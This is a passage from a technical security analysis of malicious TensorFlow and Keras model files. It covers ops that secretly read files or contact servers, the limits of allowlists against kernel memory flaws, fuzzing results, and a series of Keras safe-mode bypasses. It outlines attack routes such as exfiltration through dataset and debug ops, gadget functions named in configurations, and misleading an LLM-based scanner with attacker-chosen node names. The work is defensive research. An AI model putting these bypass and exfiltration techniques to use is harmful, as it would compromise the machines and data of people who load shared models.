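The two RPC (remote procedure call) functions are less convincing as hidden powers, because their official purpose is to communicate with other machines. Nabeel and Starov list calls to gRPC, a widely used system for remote calls, among the obvious warning signs that scanners look for. One of the labels is also doubtful. In their sample code, `rpc_client` only opens the connection, and the attacker's data arrives in the response to `rpc_call`. A language model and two specialists had looked at this entry, so the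 mistake suggests how easily ops can be misclassified.

### Why the printed demonstrations should fail

Nabeel and Starov demonstrate two attacks, each hidden in a toy model that multiplies its input by five. One reads a secret file and sends it to the attacker's server. The other fetches a malicious program from the server and saves it to the victim's disk. They say they have no op for running the program directly, so they propose adding it to the shell's startup file.

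Both demonstrations depend on `tf.py_function`, which lets a graph call an ordinary Python function. Python code joins the dataset's bytes into a string in the file-stealing model and handles the server's response in the other. TensorFlow's developers state in their documentation that a saved graph does not include the body of such a function, and they advise against using `tf.py_function` in a model that has to run in a different environment.

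For a Python function, the graph stores only a node with a label, which TensorFlow uses to look up the function in a registry in the running process's memory. If a victim loads the model in a fresh process, the registry doesn't contain that function, so the lookup fails and TensorFlow raises an error instead of returning a prediction. In the file-stealing demonstration, creating the dataset doesn't read the file, and the Python function that was supposed to read it is missing, so the file's contents never reach the network call.

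The demonstration could still appear to work for its authors if they built, saved and reloaded the model in one Python session, because the function would still be in the registry and the lookup would succeed. They don't report loading the saved model in a new process, which is what a victim would do. The printed code for the second demonstration probably fails before the model can be saved. It passes a tensor to `os.path.join`, a Python function that accepts only ordinary strings and path objects, so TensorFlow would stop with an error while tracing the model.

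Nabeel and Starov describe SavedModel as safer than pickle partly because it doesn't support running arbitrary Python code, but their own attacks depend on a SavedModel carrying Python code.

These problems affect the demonstrations, not the ops in the table. A graph can iterate over a dataset and join strings using ops alone, so an attacker doesn't need the Python step. The TensorAbuse models are better evidence that such attacks work, because a separate team ran them and observed the effects. Both studies also involve the same kinds of op, including FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 and a version of DebugIdentity.

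Nabeel and Starov propose using a language model for defense as well. After an ordinary scan, their system would extract the graph and ask a language model to find ops with any of the four abilities, look for suspicious sequences and explain its verdict. One such sequence is an op that lists files, followed by one that reads a file and one that sends data. Checking sequences improves on matching names because it can distinguish a model that reads its word list from one that reads a file and sends it away. But they give no detection rates, so it's unclear how well the system works. An attacker also chooses the node and function names that the language model reads, and might use them to mislead it. Like JFrog's inspection script, the system would load the model to extract its graph, which can run the attacker's initializers. Nabeel and Starov still strongly recommend a sandbox for any model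 from an untrusted source.

### Classifying every op

Anyone building a filter for models needs to know what each op can access, and can't rely on the op's name or stated purpose to find out. PrintV2 normally prints a message to the screen, but a different setting makes it append the message to a file. Someone who tested it only with the usual settings would conclude that it can't write to disk. To classify an op properly, a reviewer has to read its compiled kernel and consider every combination of settings and inputs.

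Even ReadFile can make network requests, because TensorFlow opens files through a shared layer of code that also accepts addresses on some cloud storage services. Add-on packages can extend this layer to other kinds of storage. One such package is tensorflow-io, which Digregorio and colleagues had to install for their experiment with TensorAbuse and a group of other exploits. What an op can access therefore depends partly on what else is installed on the machine, so a classification that is correct on one server may be wrong on another.

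At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, to go through the 1,083 interfaces once, and a complicated kernel would probably take longer. A language model can do a first pass much faster, but somebody has to check its answers, and the dangerous mistakes are the ops it wrongly labels harmless.

Each TensorFlow release can add ops or give existing ones new settings, so the reviewer has to check the changes every time. A denylist that matches ops by name lets through any op that nobody has reviewed. For example, a denylist containing only DebugIdentity doesn't block DebugIdentityV3. An allowlist is safer in this respect because it rejects an unknown op until someone approves it, but the reviewer still has to classify the permitted ops correctly.

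A mistake in a filter's list of ops doesn't always let an attack through. To send a file to a remote server, a graph needs one op that can read the file and another that can send data. Blocking every op that can send data prevents the leak, even if the graph can still read the file. But if the filter misses one op of each kind, the attack works. Blocking only ReadFile, WriteFile and the RPC ops is therefore not enough, because a dataset op can read the file and a debugging op can send it.

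Ali and Case argue that blocking legitimate interfaces is impractical because harmless models depend on them. They are right about the ops that fill word tables and the restore op, which an ordinary model uses to read its weights from disk. Their argument is less persuasive for debugging and RPC ops, which a finished model rarely needs to make a prediction. A site that hosts models could probably reject those without inconveniencing many people, but it would still have to deal with the ops that harmless models need.

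For the harder cases, Zhu and colleagues propose inspecting how a model uses its ops as well as which ops it contains. As Ali and Case summarize the proposal, a scanner would find the ops in the graph that an attacker could exploit and check their file paths and network addresses for anything suspicious. This works well for ops such as PrintV2 and DebugIdentity, whose destinations are stored in the model file as settings that a scanner can read. It works less well when an op receives its path as an input, since the graph may compute it during the run or take it from a variable.

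A stricter scanner could reject every file op unless its path is a constant that points into the model's own `assets` directory. It would accept a language model that loads its word list and reject one that reads a login key. But it would also reject the harmless models JFrog describes, which read their input from a path the user supplies. It would need an exception for the op that restores the weights, and it would cover only ops already known to open files.

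TensorFlow's developers are best placed to identify which ops can use files or the network, since they write the kernels and know when they change one. They could record this information in each op's declaration. The existing "stateful" flag doesn't provide it. The developers of each scanner now compile their own lists, which Ali and Case found to be limited and inconsistent, so different scanners can give different results for the same model.

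## Memory errors in ordinary operations and the limits of an allowlist

A filter could refuse every model that contains a file or network op, but even the strictest such filter, an allowlist that permits only arithmetic, would not protect against every flaw in TensorFlow. Many past flaws were in ops that only do arithmetic, and others were in the code that handles a graph before any op runs.

### The case for permitting only arithmetic

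Suppose a company accepts models from strangers but allows only pure ops, which cannot open files or network connections. A graph built from these ops has no ordinary way to steal data or write to disk. The allowlist would stop all four TensorAbuse attacks, because each requires an op that writes a file or contacts a server. It would also reject any op that nobody has reviewed.

Such a filter takes little compute. It decodes `saved_model.pb`, collects the op names (including those inside the function library) and compares them with the list, without running the model or inferring its author's intent.

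This is a good argument, but it assumes that:

- the reviewer has classified every permitted op correctly;
- every permitted kernel is free of exploitable errors, for all the inputs and settings that a model's author could choose;
- the code that reads and prepares the graph is sound as well.

Reviewers can misclassify an op that seems to do almost nothing. ImmutableConst takes its value from a region of memory, but a reviewer who went by the name would probably have approved it, because it sounds like Const, which holds fixed values inside the graph. TensorFlow's 2021 advisories include an "arbitrary memory read" in ImmutableConst. Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2021) describes an out-of-bounds read in the op that discloses sensitive information.

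### What the advisories contain

TensorFlow's maintainers number their security advisories by year, reaching 200 for 2021, 170 for 2022 and 20 for 2023. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), Lai, Chen and colleagues give a running total of TensorFlow flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database: 34 in 2020, 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023. They also searched TensorFlow's code changes for fixes that looked related to security. After reviewing these by hand, they counted 2,154 vulnerabilities, about five times the official number. Their search terms included "dead code" and "out of memory", so many of the extra vulnerabilities may be of little use to an attacker.

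Many of the advisories concern ops that a useful allowlist would have to admit. For example, TensorFlow lists:

- a division by zero in Conv2D, which slides small filters over an image;
- a failed internal check in MaxPool, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each patch;
- an out-of-bounds memory access in Dequantize, which converts compressed whole numbers back into ordinary decimals.

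These three flaws would not be equally useful to an attacker. The table groups all 20 entries for 2023 by effect, as inferred from their titles.

| Effect | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 14 | RandomShuffle, AudioSpectrogram |
| Out-of-bounds read | 3 | DynamicStitch, GRUBlockCellGrad |
| Heap overflow or double free | 2 | AvgPoolGrad, FractionalMaxPool |
| Integer overflow with no stated effect | 1 | EditDistance |

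The heap is memory that a program takes in blocks as it needs them. A heap overflow is an access past the end of a block. A double free occurs when the program gives the same block back twice, which can corrupt its record of which memory is in use.

The first 20 entries for 2021 are similar, with 15 crashes, four heap overflows or out-of-bounds writes, and one unclear case. Most of the entries in both samples would therefore let an attacker stop TensorFlow but not control it. The crashes usually come from arithmetic errors, such as dividing by zero, or from attempts to use an invalid memory address. In three of the 29 crashes, TensorFlow stops itself deliberately because an internal check has failed. A crash is more serious on a server that other people depend on than on a researcher's laptop.

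An out-of-bounds read can reveal whatever is next to a tensor in memory, such as part of another user's input, if the graph returns it. Memory corruption is the main route to arbitrary code execution, but not every case is exploitable. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* describes a 2022 flaw in FractionalMaxPool and FractionalAvgPool as leading to "a crash or remote code execution", which is an assessment of what might be possible rather than a working attack.

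Advisory titles are only a rough guide to severity. A "segfault" means that the operating system stopped the program for accessing memory it shouldn't have. The cause may be a harmless read from an invalid address or a write whose location an attacker could learn to control. Descriptions of the same flaw sometimes differ too. TensorFlow lists an out-of-bounds write in its graph optimizer, while GitLab's description of what seems to be the same flaw mentions only an out-of-bounds read or a crash.

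### How an op writes outside its memory

A bug in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, allowed an arithmetic op to corrupt memory. OSV's *Buffer overflow in `CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE` on TFLite* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, traces the bug to one variable in a convolution kernel.

The kernel computes one number per output channel at each of several positions, then makes a second pass to add a bias, which is a fixed number for each channel. After each position, the second pass moved forward by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels.

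Suppose the result has four positions and two output channels. The kernel needs eight slots of memory, numbered 0 to 7. If the input has five channels, the kernel behaves like this:

| Position | Slots it should change | Slots it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 10 and 11 |
| 4 | 6 and 7 | 15 and 16 |

The last four slots belong to something else. The model's author chooses the number of channels, which affects how far past the end the kernel goes, and the biases, which determine what it adds there. If one of those slots holds the address of the code that the program will run next, changing it could make the program run different code. But the attacker has to know what is in those slots, and operating systems deliberately make memory layouts hard to predict. OSV rates the flaw's severity as high but the attack as complex.

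A reviewer could not infer this memory error from the op's purpose. They would correctly classify the op as pure arithmetic, and it would behave correctly in any model with equal numbers of input and output channels.

Very large sizes cause similar errors. Programs often store a size as a 32-bit whole number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647 if it also has to represent negative values. A larger result wraps around to a wrong and possibly negative number. A program that uses that number to reserve memory may reserve far too little. GitLab gives the example of a full-HD screen recording. Each frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three color values each, or 6,220,800 numbers, so a recording of 346 frames is just over the limit. A screen recorder would produce such a file within seconds, so the error doesn't require a specially crafted file.

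Lai and colleagues studied 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and four other projects, and attribute 950 of them to poor control over resources such as tensors, memory and pointers. In one common form, the code doesn't check a tensor's shape before using it. A convolution kernel has to handle every combination of image size, filter size, step and padding, and its programmers can easily overlook combinations that no sensible model would contain but an attacker could supply.

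### Flaws in the loader, shape inference and the optimizer

Even if every permitted kernel had no bugs, TensorFlow would still have to read the graph, work out its tensor shapes and possibly optimize it before running any kernel. TensorFlow's advisories include flaws at each of these stages.

TensorFlow could crash while reading a graph because it did not fully check a SavedModel's constant nodes (2020), or because a function in the file called itself (2022). Such a function keeps calling itself until the program runs out of the memory it uses to track nested calls. Checking op names wouldn't detect this, because the function could consist entirely of permitted ops apart from the call to itself. Another advisory covers an out-of-bounds read in the ops that restore saved tensors. Most models need these ops while loading.

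Shape inference computes only sizes, but its code can also contain memory errors. TensorFlow lists out-of-bounds accesses in shape inference for QuantizeV2 and ReverseSequence, and a mix-up between data types in shape inference for ConcatV2, an op that joins tensors. An allowlist can block such flaws in forbidden ops only if the filter reads the decoded file and rejects the model before TensorFlow starts building the graph. If the filter loads the model to list its ops, the flawed code runs before the filter can reject it.

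Grappler, TensorFlow's graph optimizer, has two advisories for out-of-bounds writes in 2022 alone. Optimizers tend to rely on assumptions about a graph's structure, and Lai and colleagues cite a Grappler flaw as a case where a simple alteration could break such assumptions. Cybersecurity Help describes another Grappler flaw that causes a crash when a crafted SavedModel lacks a particular kind of node. An allowlist can't catch this because it checks only the ops a graph contains.

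### Reaching these flaws through a model file

Researchers took several years to show how many of TensorFlow's flaws a model file could trigger. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017), Xiao, Li and colleagues named malformed models as one of three ways to attack a machine-learning application, along with malformed inputs and malformed training data. They thought flaws were almost unavoidable because TensorFlow then had over 887,000 lines of code and depended on 97 Python modules.

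They had little evidence about TensorFlow itself. The two flaws they listed for it were in Python packages that TensorFlow or its applications used, one for numerical work and one for sound files. They listed the threat from each as denial of service, meaning that an attacker could make an application unusable. They gained remote control of a machine by using a crafted image to exploit a flaw in the OpenCV image library, but the program they attacked was a sample for a different framework, Caffe.

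TensorFlow credited Tencent's Blade Team with all of its 2018 advisories. Some concerned image files, but one was an out-of-bounds read in a checkpoint's metadata file, and another was a flaw in how TensorFlow's converter for phone models parsed its input. Attackers could therefore target the code that reads model files as well as the code that reads images.

*AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Baidu and the University of California, Riverside, presents a tool that looks for flaws in TensorFlow by making small changes to saved Keras models. The tool decodes the graph, changes parts of it while respecting the dependencies between nodes, and produces a valid model. Changing random bytes in `saved_model.pb` doesn't work well because TensorFlow usually rejects the damaged file before running any of it.

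The tool also chooses values that are likely to expose bugs. It tries empty tensors and dimensions of zero, because programmers often forget to handle them. It keeps the number of dimensions small, since most ops immediately reject a tensor with too many. It also accounts for relationships between inputs, because some ops go wrong only when two tensors that should match do not.

Feng and colleagues generated models for 66 known TensorFlow flaws and found six new ones in version 2.4.3. If a saved model contains the strange values that trigger a flaw, the victim only has to run it with normal input. People often demonstrate flaws instead with a few lines of Python that call one op with such values, which a developer could dismiss as a call nobody would write. Their study doesn't show how many of the 66 flaws allow anything worse than a crash.

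### A six-op allowlist for an image classifier

A small classifier for handwritten digits needs only six kinds of op. Suppose the input is a 28 × 28 pixel grayscale image, and the author has stored the weights as constants in the graph, so there is no checkpoint to restore.

| Op | What it does here | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Receives the image | 28 × 28 × 1 |
| Const | Holds the filters, the weights and the new shape for Reshape | Various |
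| Conv2D | Applies eight filters of 5 × 5 pixels | 24 × 24 × 8 |
| MaxPool | Keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 patch | 12 × 12 × 8 |
| Reshape | Arranges the values in one row | 1 × 1,152 |
| MatMul | Multiplies the row by a 1,152 × 10 matrix of weights | 1 × 10 |

The result is one score for each digit, and the calling program picks the highest. A company that wanted models of this kind could permit these six ops and refuse everything else.

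The company's allowlist would reject any graph containing ReadFile, PrintV2 or DebugIdentityV3. If a graph passes, the company knows only that every node uses one of the six names. The allowlist does not check that the convolution filters are 5 × 5 pixels, that the pooling patches have a sensible size, or that the new shape holds 1,152 values. An attacker could submit a graph with the same nodes in the same order and change only the numbers.

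The filter would have let through graphs that trigger these past flaws, at least on versions of TensorFlow that had them:

| Op | Flaw | Year | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Const | Incomplete checks on constant nodes in a SavedModel | 2020 | Crash |
| Conv2D | Division by zero | 2021 | Crash |
| Conv2D | Floating-point exception | 2022 | Crash |
| MaxPool | Failed internal check | 2022 | Crash |
| Reshape | Overflow in the number of elements | 2022 | Crash |

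No TensorFlow advisory reports memory corruption in any of these six ops by name. On this evidence, the filter would have limited a malicious author to crashing the process instead of taking over the machine. The Grappler flaws might have allowed more, but it is unclear from their descriptions whether a graph made of these six ops could trigger them.

The result is less reassuring for a more realistic classifier. Many image models use FusedBatchNorm, which rescales values between layers, and some use Transpose to reorder the color channels. TensorFlow published an advisory in 2021 for a heap overflow in each. Models compressed for speed may need Dequantize, which had out-of-bounds heap flaws in both 2021 and 2022. Each op the company adds to the allowlist for its customers brings in another kernel that may have memory errors of its own.

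A name check also ignores several other parts of the file:

- **Shapes and constant values.** These determine how much memory a kernel uses and which parts of it the kernel touches.
- **Settings.** A convolution's settings include its step size, its padding and the order of the image's dimensions.
- **Devices.** A node can request a particular processor, and the same op has different kernels on an ordinary processor and a graphics card.
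- **Asset file names.** A SavedModel lists its assets separately from its nodes. According to TensorFlow's documentation, each entry should be a bare file name such as "vocab.txt", without any directories.

The digit classifier needs no assets, so the company could reject any model that has them. For models that need a word list, it would be safer for the filter to reject any asset filename containing a directory than to rely on the loader to check.

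The company could also set a maximum size for each tensor, reject dimensions of zero, and require each layer's output to match the next layer's input. These checks would have blocked the known flaws that depend on zero or enormous sizes. But to write complete rules, someone would have to know every combination of values that each kernel handles badly, and anyone who knew that could fix the kernel instead.

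### Kernel flaws found in 2025 and 2026

Keeping TensorFlow up to date removes the flaws in the table, so an allowlist's safety depends mostly on flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Two recent projects looked for such flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures.

Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, used a fuzzer that keeps any input that reaches new code and modifies that input further. The fuzzer needs a small test program for each TensorFlow function. Writing these by hand would take a long time, so they used a language model. They got working test programs for 662 of 1,452 functions and fuzzed each for eight hours.

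The paper reports 22 new bugs in TensorFlow, whose developers had confirmed 21 and fixed one by the time of the paper. Six were segmentation faults, two were floating-point exceptions, and three were inconsistencies between CPUs and GPUs. None was classified as a memory overflow.

One of these inconsistencies was in BiasAdd, which most image classifiers use to add a bias to each channel. The GPU kernel crashed when given a two-dimensional tensor and a setting meant for images, while the CPU kernel accepted the same input. A company that tested BiasAdd only on CPUs could therefore approve it and still have its GPU servers crash.

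Qin and colleagues found no memory overflows, which is mildly encouraging, but their method wasn't well suited to finding those caused by very large sizes. They limited each input to 128 bytes and, by default, kept tensor dimensions small. They also had no working test for more than half of the functions.

*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focused on extreme sizes and settings. The researchers wrote out the mathematical rules that an op's parameters must satisfy, such as the relationship between a convolution's input size, filter size, step and output size. A solver then generated many unusual combinations that obeyed these rules. The researchers ran them on an Nvidia graphics card with an Nvidia tool that reports invalid memory accesses even when the program appears to work.

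In TensorFlow 2.20.0, they found two flaws in Conv2D, and TensorFlow's developers confirmed both. One is an out-of-bounds read that can pass unnoticed or cause a crash later. The other is an integer overflow that makes TensorFlow stop with a failed check. The six-op allowlist would admit a graph that triggers either one, so the digit classifier is exposed to an out-of-bounds read as well as crashes.

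Li and colleagues also found several out-of-bounds writes, but those were in PyTorch. Of the 13 bugs they found in three frameworks, five corrupted or misread memory without any visible error. Researchers who look only for crashes would have missed those five, so the advisory record may be incomplete even for years with many advisories.

### What the shorter list means

TensorFlow's list of advisories ends with the twentieth entry for 2023, but researchers found new flaws in common ops in the recent searches, so the lack of later entries doesn't mean that there are no flaws left to find. Years of fuzzing and repair have probably made the kernels safer, and the recent searches found no out-of-bounds write in TensorFlow.

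TensorFlow's security advisories now leave out many flaws by design, because its narrower definition of a security issue excludes memory errors that only a malicious model can trigger. Li and colleagues reported their findings as ordinary issues in the projects' public code repositories. A company that relies on an allowlist can therefore no longer learn about such flaws from the advisories alone.

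Fixes for ordinary bugs may take longer to reach users than fixes for security flaws. In 2022, TensorFlow's maintainers typically put security fixes into the next release and into several older releases they still supported. According to GitLab, for example, they applied a number of fixes to versions 2.8.4, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1 as well as 2.11. They have not promised to do the same for ordinary bugs. Tools that warn companies about outdated software usually look for published vulnerability numbers, so they may not flag a version whose known flaws have no number.

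Counting identifiers from other databases doesn't solve the problem. MITRE's *TensorFlow HDF5 Library Uncontrolled Search Path Element Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) is a new entry in the public catalog of flaws, with a number assigned by the bug-buying program ZDI. It concerns where TensorFlow looks for a library, and exploiting it requires existing access to the machine. OSV's 2026 entry for the convolution error describes a flaw that TensorFlow had already listed in 2022. Neither entry should be counted as a new kernel flaw. GitLab's list still had no heading for any year after 2024, months after MITRE's entry became public.

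### Using an allowlist with a sandbox

An allowlist is still worth having because it would deter many attackers. Without one, an attacker can overwrite a file with a single WriteFile node, which works on every version of TensorFlow and takes little skill. With one, the attacker has to find a suitable memory error in a permitted op or in the graph-handling code, then build an exploit that works on the victim's TensorFlow version and hardware.

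A short allowlist also blocks a lot of flawed code. None of the 20 advisories for 2023 names any of the digit classifier's six ops. One concerns convolution, but in TensorFlow Lite, which has its own kernels. Three of the 20 describe flaws in gradient ops, which models need for training but not for making predictions. Cybersecurity Help also traces one of the FusedBatchNorm flaws to the op's gradient version, so a service that only makes predictions could allow the ordinary op and still block that flaw.

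These benefits shrink as the list grows. A company with one type of model can keep a short list and also check shapes, while a public hosting site has to accept every kind of model and would need to permit hundreds of ops. The most restrictive option is to fix the graph and let outsiders supply only the weights. This removes their control over ops and settings but requires everyone to use the same architecture.

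An allowlist alone is a poor substitute for a sandbox because it doesn't limit the damage after an allowed op is exploited. An attacker who exploits a bug in Conv2D gains all the permissions of the TensorFlow process and is no longer limited to TensorFlow's ops. A sandbox around the process would still limit the damage, whichever op the attacker exploited.

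## Keras safe mode and its bypasses

Filtering ops does not stop Python code in a model file, because that code can access the machine without using TensorFlow's ops. Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, lets a model's author include such code, but its safe mode setting blocks the most direct way of doing so. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways around safe mode, and Keras's developers patched them one at a time.

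### Python code in a Lambda layer

People build Keras models from layers, which are ready-made steps such as Dense, the Wx + b calculation described earlier. A Lambda layer wraps a Python function that the model's author wrote. A harmless function might divide pixel values by 255 so that they fall between 0 and 1.

A saved TensorFlow graph of that function would contain only ops, in this case a division. When Keras saves a Lambda layer, however, it keeps the function itself as bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python's interpreter runs. In *CVE-2026-12481*, the security company Corgea traces the loading code. Keras stores the bytecode as text in the model's configuration. To load it, Keras decodes the text, rebuilds the compiled code and wraps it in a new Python function.

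Python bytecode in a Lambda layer gives an attacker much more freedom than a graph does. A call to Python's `open` function doesn't survive in a saved graph, but inside a Lambda layer it runs on the recipient's machine. The attacker doesn't have to search TensorFlow for ops with hidden abilities, and can start another program directly instead of writing a file and waiting for something to run it. The only limitation is that bytecode needs Python, so a phone or C++ program that runs only graphs can't execute it.

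Code in a Lambda layer can run as soon as somebody loads the model. When Keras loads a functional model, in which layers can branch and rejoin, it restores the connections by calling each layer on its inputs. Calling a Lambda layer runs the function inside it. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) demonstrates this with a model whose code runs during loading, before anyone requests a prediction.

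### What safe mode blocks

Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which is on by default. If a `.keras` file contains a Lambda layer with embedded bytecode, `load_model` raises an error. A user who trusts the model's author can load it by passing `safe_mode=False`.

Earlier versions had no such check. The CERT Coordination Center notified Google of this flaw in January 2024 and published a note on it in April as CVE-2024-3660. Google had objected that it was not a vulnerability, and the note lists Google as "Not Affected". The center compared Lambda layers to pickle, since both package data together with code, and told users to upgrade to 2.13 or later.

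The center itself pointed out that upgrading was only a partial fix. Safe mode covered only the `.keras` format, a ZIP archive containing the weights and a configuration file called `config.json`. It did not check older Keras models saved as SavedModel directories or as HDF5 files, which usually end in `.h5`. HDF5 is a general-purpose format for large arrays of numbers, and Keras had long used it to save complete models.

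The center also advised framework developers to restrict any code that a model can contain, for example by permitting only a safe subset of the language or by running the code in a sandbox. Keras's developers chose to refuse all embedded bytecode. They then had to control which existing Python functions a model could use, and most of the later flaws arose in those controls.

| Flaw | What the model takes advantage of | Advisory | Fixed in Keras |
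|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Python functions already on the machine | March 2025 | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | Keras's own download function | August 2025 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Keras's own way of turning safe mode off | September 2025 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | An older file format | September 2025 | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-49655 | A layer that loads PyTorch components | October 2025 | 3.11.3 |
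| CVE-2026-1669 | Weights that point to other files | February 2026 | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | A safe-mode setting with no value | July 2026 | 3.15.0 |

### Functions named in the configuration

A `.keras` file doesn't need to contain any code to get code to run. Its configuration describes each layer by naming a Python class and giving its settings. In simplified form, a layer with ten outputs looks like this:

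```
{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 10}}
```

The loader imports the module, finds the class and creates the layer. Before version 3.9, it would import any module available on the machine and accept plain functions as well as classes.

Digregorio and colleagues found this bypass by manually reading the source code of the then-latest version of Keras, mainly the parts that deal with security. They chose Keras and Skops, a format for another library, because both were advertised as secure and able to store a complete model in one file. At the time, safe mode and the `.keras` format had no CVEs. The researchers wrote a configuration that put Python's standard function for starting programs in place of a layer. They put the function's arguments in the part of the file that normally records how layers connect. Loading the file started the program, even with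 safe mode on.

JFrog reached the same result through a Lambda layer. The layer can name an existing function instead of embedding bytecode, and safe mode checked only for the label that marks embedded code. Keras always passes a tensor as the function's first argument and requires the other arguments to be named, which makes most dangerous functions fail. But JFrog found a harmless-looking function in Python's standard library that accepts a tensor as its first argument and applies another function of the caller's choice to every item in a list. An attacker can choose one that runs system commands.

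*Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), from Luxembourg's incident response center CIRCL, reproduces the advisory for CVE-2025-1550. The advisory gives one workaround, which is to load only models from trusted sources and "model archives created with Keras". The second condition is hard to check because an attacker can edit the configuration of an archive that Keras created.

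Keras 3.9 restricted imports to Keras and three related packages. Eight days after the release, JFrog published a way around this using `get_file`, a Keras function that downloads a file from a web address and saves it in a directory the caller chooses. A Lambda layer could still refer to `get_file` because the function belongs to Keras. A model could then replace the victim's list of accepted login keys with the attacker's, much as JFrog's WriteFile model does.

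This bypass became CVE-2025-8747. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) suggests three remedies: an option to refuse every Lambda layer, an option to list the functions that Lambda layers may call, and an audit of the Keras packages for "gadget functions". A gadget is existing trusted code that an attacker can put to another use.

CVE-2025-9906 allowed a model's configuration to turn off safe mode by calling Keras's own functions. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting keras package, versions [,3.11.0)* (2025) describes a configuration that first calls the function that turns safe mode off, then includes a Lambda layer with malicious code. Safe mode is already off when the loader reaches that layer, so the loader accepts it. Digregorio and colleagues, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it with an internal function that can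 change any of Keras's global settings, so a denylist containing only the function Snyk describes would have missed their attack.

In Keras 3.11.0, the developers fixed both flaws with a stricter rule. Anything the loader takes from a module must still come from an approved package, but it must now also descend from KerasSaveable, the class behind layers and other objects that belong in a saved model. The rule rejects a download function even if it comes from an approved package. The developers also put several internal functions on a denylist. But a genuine Keras layer can still do something dangerous when the loader creates it.

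Digregorio and colleagues conclude that `.keras` behaves like a code-based format even though its configuration is JSON, a plain-text data format that can't execute anything itself. The loader turns names in the file into Python objects and function calls, so safety depends on which names the loader accepts.

### The format that ignored the flag

Digregorio and colleagues also found that safe mode had no effect on HDF5 files. If a user called `load_model` on an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras sent the file to an older loader without passing on the setting, and gave no warning. An attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer with malicious code.

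Keras's documentation did say that the setting applied only to the newer format. But in OSV's advisory on the ignored setting (2025), the reporter says that none of the several colleagues they asked, all security researchers, expected Keras to ignore it, even after reading the documentation. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from only a few people, though they were unusually well qualified.

The researchers first reported the flaw to Google's open-source security team, which marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that the earlier function-reuse flaw had changed its view. It called safe mode "maybe a poor name", and added that it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree.

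The reporter had suggested showing an error message whenever someone used safe mode with an HDF5 file. The Keras developers went further and made safe mode check the Lambda layers in those files too. Google assigned the flaw CVE-2025-9905.

These two responses are compatible, because a filter can be worth repairing and still be too weak to rely on, but they give users mixed signals. Keras continues to publish safe-mode bypasses as vulnerabilities, which suggests that its developers intend to defend safe mode as a barrier.

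Many users may also lack the fix. OSV lists only versions from 3.0.0 as affected, although the CERT Coordination Center had described the same gap in versions 2.13 and later. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads for three weeks after the March 2025 security release, 3.9.0. That release had the most downloads, followed by two versions from 2023: 2.15.0 with 1.1 million and 2.13.1 with 900,000. Download counts include automated installations, so they don't show how many people use each version.

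### How practitioners understood the setting

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners to find out whether names like "safe mode" affect how secure people feel. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, and didn't reveal that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers only the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. Nine of the 53 specialized in cybersecurity.

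Participants rated how comfortable they would be running four short scripts that load a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch, whose `weights_only` setting limits what a file can contain.

| | Keras, safe mode off | Keras, safe mode on | PyTorch, setting off | PyTorch, setting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort, out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
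| Participants worried about arbitrary code execution | 44 | 8 | 28 | 13 |

With safe mode on, four of the nine security specialists still worried about code execution, compared with four of the other 44 participants. Such a large and consistent change in comfort would be very unlikely by chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹), and the effect was about twice as strong as for PyTorch. The researchers suggest that the names of the settings may explain part of this difference. Another possible reason is that the PyTorch script required participants to get the model's code separately, which is also a risk.

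Users have reason to feel more comfortable with safe mode on, because it blocks the simplest attack. The survey can't distinguish justified comfort from misplaced trust, and seeing two nearly identical scripts may have drawn participants' attention to the setting. The sample was also small and unrepresentative. Still, most participants had stopped worrying about code execution, even though the researchers had working attacks against safe mode.

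### Layers that load other things

Version 3.11.0 fixed two bypasses. It also introduced a new one, CVE-2025-49655, according to HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025). Keras's TorchModuleWrapper layer lets a model contain a component from PyTorch, another machine-learning framework. The model's configuration stores that component as text, and Keras rebuilt it by calling PyTorch's loader with the `weights_only` restriction turned off. PyTorch then used pickle, so a malicious file could run any function during loading.

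Neither of the earlier rules could stop this attack, because TorchModuleWrapper is a genuine layer in an approved package. The victim must have PyTorch installed but doesn't have to use it for the model's calculations. HiddenLayer showed this by loading a malicious model from Hugging Face with Keras set to use JAX. It reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, and the developers published a fix two weeks later.

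StringLookup is one of two other layers that had similar problems. It converts words to numbers and can load its word list from a file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) explains that a crafted model could point the layer to any local file or remote address, even in safe mode. On a company's server, an attacker could use a remote address to send requests to internal machines that outsiders can't reach.

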